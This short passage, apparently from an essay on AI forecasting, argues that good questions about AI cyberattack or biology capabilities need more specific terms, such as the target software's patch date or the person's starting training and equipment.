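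It is still possible to write good forecasting questions about other AI capabilities, but they would need more terms than the model question about video. A question about cyberattacks should specify the software, the date of its latest security updates, and whether the defenders have the same AI. A question about biology should specify the person's starting training and equipment, and which physical step counts as success.
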